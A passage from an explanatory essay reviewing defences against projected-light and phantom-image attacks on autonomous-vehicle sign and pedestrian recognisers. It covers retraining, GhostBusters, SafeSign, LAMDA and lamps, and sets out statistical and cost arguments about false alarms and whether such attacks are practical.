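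These tests favoured the defence because the patterns were computed on the original recognisers, before retraining. Lovisotto and colleagues acknowledge that they tested an adaptive defender but not an adaptive attacker. New patterns computed on the retrained recognisers would probably succeed more often.

The evidence for retraining is stronger against attackers who have to compute their patterns on a different model. Patterns computed on the two object detectors or on the other recogniser fooled the retrained recognisers in 0.0% of frames at all three light levels tested. Retraining could therefore be worthwhile even if it does not stop an attacker with full access to the model.

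Shuvo and Hossain are more pessimistic about anamorphic images, arguing that adversarial training cannot cover every shape these images can take. But training may not need to include every case, since the retrained recognisers resisted many projections even though their training included none.

### GhostBusters under white-box attack

Nassi and colleagues tested GhostBusters with eight white-box attacks. Under attack, its four networks together were more accurate than any one of them alone, by more than 50% on average. They argue that an attacker who fools one network will usually be caught by another. For example, projecting a sign onto a smooth wall may hide the projection's texture, but a smooth wall is an unlikely place for a sign.

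A projector probably could not reproduce all of the changes in this test. The eight attacks are general methods for altering a model's input, and Nassi and colleagues do not describe projecting the results. A digital attack can darken pixels below the level set by ambient light. It can also alter the area around the sign, which is the context network's only input, or the motion map that the depth network uses. A projected pattern affects the surroundings only where its light falls, and it barely affects how a flat wall appears to move as the car passes.

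In these respects, the test gave the attacker too much power. It was also too restrictive in one way, because it altered existing images and did not let the attacker look for a better surface, such as a digital billboard. The result supports combining several cues but does not measure how often a determined attacker with a projector would succeed.

### Later defences against light

In *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Cao, Yuan and colleagues tested a defence called SafeSign against SLAP-style projections, infrared spots, laser lines and shadows. SafeSign is a neural network that repairs the image before the recogniser receives it. It combines several images of a sign, on the principle that light affects each view differently. Six images were enough for good results. They trained it on signs that another network had disfigured in many ways, so it did not need examples of a particular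 attack.

With 3,000 attacked images of each kind, SafeSign raised the average accuracy of three recognition models from about 40% to 94.7%. It changed their accuracy on unaltered signs by less than half a percentage point. Adversarial training on all four kinds of light did 13.8 points worse on average.

The test may have made the repair too easy. Cao and colleagues built each input from randomly chosen images of one type of sign, not necessarily successive views of the same sign. A real projection would put the same pattern into every view, leaving less undamaged information to combine. The attack images were also designed to fool the recognisers alone. SafeSign is itself a neural network, so an attacker with access to it could design images to fool SafeSign and a recogniser together.

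A newer method, LAMDA, trains the recogniser to match each image to a written description of its sign, such as "Octagonal red sign; mandatory stop." MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, used a vision-language model to write the descriptions. The matching is meant to tie the label to properties such as shape and border, which stray light does not easily change. The finished recogniser does not need the descriptions, so it runs as fast as before.

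MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested LAMDA against simulated shadows, simulated natural light such as sunlight and headlights, and printed stickers, but not projectors. LAMDA improved accuracy against all three attacks on every model, by up to 13.2 percentage points for natural light and 12.5 for shadows. The 13.2-point gain still left accuracy at only about 55%. They computed the attacks using models other than those they tested, and left attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

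They also compared LAMDA with nine standard defences, each of which made at least one result worse. On one model, JPEG compression improved accuracy by 8.7 points against stickers but reduced it by 11.8 points against shadows. Compression mainly removes fine detail, whereas a shadow changes the brightness of a large area. Projectors already blur fine detail, so compression is unlikely to be a good defence against projected attacks.

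A filter in front of the camera may be harder to get around than software. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on sign recognition that uses a near-infrared display, whose moving lights form a picture. It proposes filters that block near-infrared light, along with a software detector. An attacker who knows about such a filter still cannot get infrared light through it and would have to use visible light, which drivers and passers-by can notice. Kühr and colleagues also built a visible version of their display, which these filters would not block.

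### Leaving the projector less room

Gnanasambandam and colleagues suggest changing the scene instead of the model. One could keep a sign's most important features close to the camera's maximum brightness, so that extra light hardly registers, or constantly shine a known pattern on the sign. They present both as ideas for future research and did not test them.

The contrast formula from earlier gives an idea of what a lamp could do. SLAP's projector put 800 lux on the stop sign, which in 120 lux of ambient light produced a contrast of 7.7 to 1. A lamp that added 2,000 lux would reduce this to

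(2,120 + 800) / 2,120 = 1.4 to 1.

To restore the original contrast, the attacker would need about 14,000 lux, almost 18 times as much. The sign was 60 centimetres wide, so the lamp would need to deliver only about 600 lumens, less than a typical household bulb emits.

Many signs have no power supply, and strong lamps could dazzle drivers. A lamp also may not protect every model, since SLAP still hid the floodlit sign from the original Lisa-CNN in most frames.

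Keeping features near the maximum brightness the camera can record is harder, because most cameras shorten their exposure in bright light to prevent this. An overly bright sign may also lose detail that the recogniser needs. Neither measure would stop phantoms, because nobody can light every wall where an attacker might project a pedestrian.

### How many false alarms zero errors can hide

GhostBusters flagged no real signs in its main test, but a test of limited size cannot show that the false-positive rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of testing n real signs without a single false alarm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

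(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The GhostBusters test set had 5,108 images of real and phantom signs. If 2,500 of them showed real signs, the false-positive rate could be as high as 0.12%. A car that passes 1,000 signs a day would then have up to 1.2 false alarms a day.

| Real signs tested without an error | Highest plausible false-positive rate | False alarms per car at that rate |
|---|---|---|
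| 250 | 1.2% | 12 a day |
| 2,500 | 0.12% | 1.2 a day |
| 25,000 | 0.012% | 1 every 8 days |
| 1.1 million | 0.00027% | 1 a year |

These are upper limits, so the true rate could be much lower. But the formula assumes independent images, and several frames of the same sign are not independent. If the 2,500 images showed only 250 different signs, the first row might be closer to the truth. Even these limits are too optimistic, because Nassi and colleagues set the threshold on the test images.

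Phantoms are presumably very rare, so even a low false-positive rate could mean that almost all alarms are false. If one sign in a million is a phantom and the false-positive rate is 0.12%, the detector raises about 1,200 false alarms for every phantom it catches. A driver who received these warnings would soon ignore them.

### Braking for nothing or hitting someone

What a false alarm costs depends on what the car does with it. Suppose the car ignores every pedestrian that the detector flags as fake. Let q be the share of detected pedestrians that are phantoms, t the true-positive rate and a the false-positive rate. As before, H is the harm of hitting a real person and B the harm of braking for nothing. Ignoring flagged pedestrians reduces harm on average only if

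q × t × B > (1 − q) × a × H.

The left side is the needless braking that the detector prevents, and the right side is the harm to real people whom it wrongly flags. Rearranged, the condition is

a < t × (B / H) × q / (1 − q).

Suppose hitting someone is 1,000 times as bad as braking needlessly, and the detector catches 99.4% of phantoms. If one detected pedestrian in a million is a phantom, the detector does more good than harm only if its false-positive rate, the share of real pedestrians it classifies as phantoms, is below about one in a billion. Even if half the detected pedestrians are phantoms, the rate has to be below 0.1%, and MagainoClassifier's is 2.6%.

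The ratio of 1,000 is an assumption. Sudden braking on a motorway can cause a serious crash, which makes B larger. With a ratio of 10, the required rate for one phantom in a million is about one in ten million, still far lower than these tests could demonstrate.

A detector should therefore not cancel emergency braking by itself. It could prompt a check against other sensors, slow the car gently while gathering more frames, or save the footage for investigators. Ignoring a real speed-limit sign is usually less dangerous than ignoring a person, especially if the car has a map with speed limits, so a detector could have more influence over how the car responds to signs.

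A detector that can overrule the recogniser also gives attackers a new target. If a car ignored every sign that looked projected, an attacker could try to make a real stop sign look projected, perhaps just by shining a bright light on it. The car would then miss the sign without the attacker having to fool the recogniser. Tests of such a detector should cover this case too, but the published GhostBusters results cover only attempts to pass phantoms off as real.

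### Why not just knock the sign over?

Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, question whether anyone would bother with a subtle attack on a stop sign. An attacker could knock the sign over, put a bag over it or cover it with a picture of another sign. These methods require no knowledge of machine learning, work from every angle and in any light, and succeed every time. People and wind already knock signs over.

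Their objection also concerns what engineers should work on. Even without an attacker, a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs and with road signs printed on shirts. A system that handles these cases safely should also limit the damage from a projected perturbation. Gilmer and colleagues doubt the value of a classifier that resists tiny changes but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs. Adversarial training produced a small trade-off of this kind in Lovisotto and colleagues' tests.

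Lovisotto and colleagues partly accept the comparison, writing that a sticker that always hides a sign from cars is equivalent to removing or covering the sign. They argue for projectors on the basis of timing, because a projection can target a single car, whereas a fallen sign affects everyone and the next driver may report it. Gilmer and colleagues themselves note that a less noticeable attack can give the attacker deniability or more time before discovery.

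Working from a distance is less of an advantage for SLAP, because even an expensive projector has to be within about 13 metres of the sign. The attacker also needs a power source, a clear view and dim light, so someone who only wants cars to miss a stop sign has easier options.

The case for using phantoms instead of physical objects is stronger when the attacker hacks a billboard. The attacker can be far away, the image may last half a second, and nothing remains at the roadside for investigators to find. A false sign or a cardboard pedestrian could have the same effect on a car, but someone has to place it there and it leaves physical evidence. The billboard attack requires access to a suitable billboard, and Nassi and colleagues did not hack a real one.

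There appear to be no publicly confirmed cases of criminals using a projector or a hacked screen to mislead a car. The known incidents outside research are milder, such as Jason Carr's stop-sign T-shirt and the Waymo car that braked for an advertisement on a bus. The lack of cases suggests that such attacks are rare, but it is not strong evidence that they never happen. A driver whose car brakes for a half-second phantom may blame a software fault, and the mistake may go unnoticed unless someone saves and examines the camera footage.
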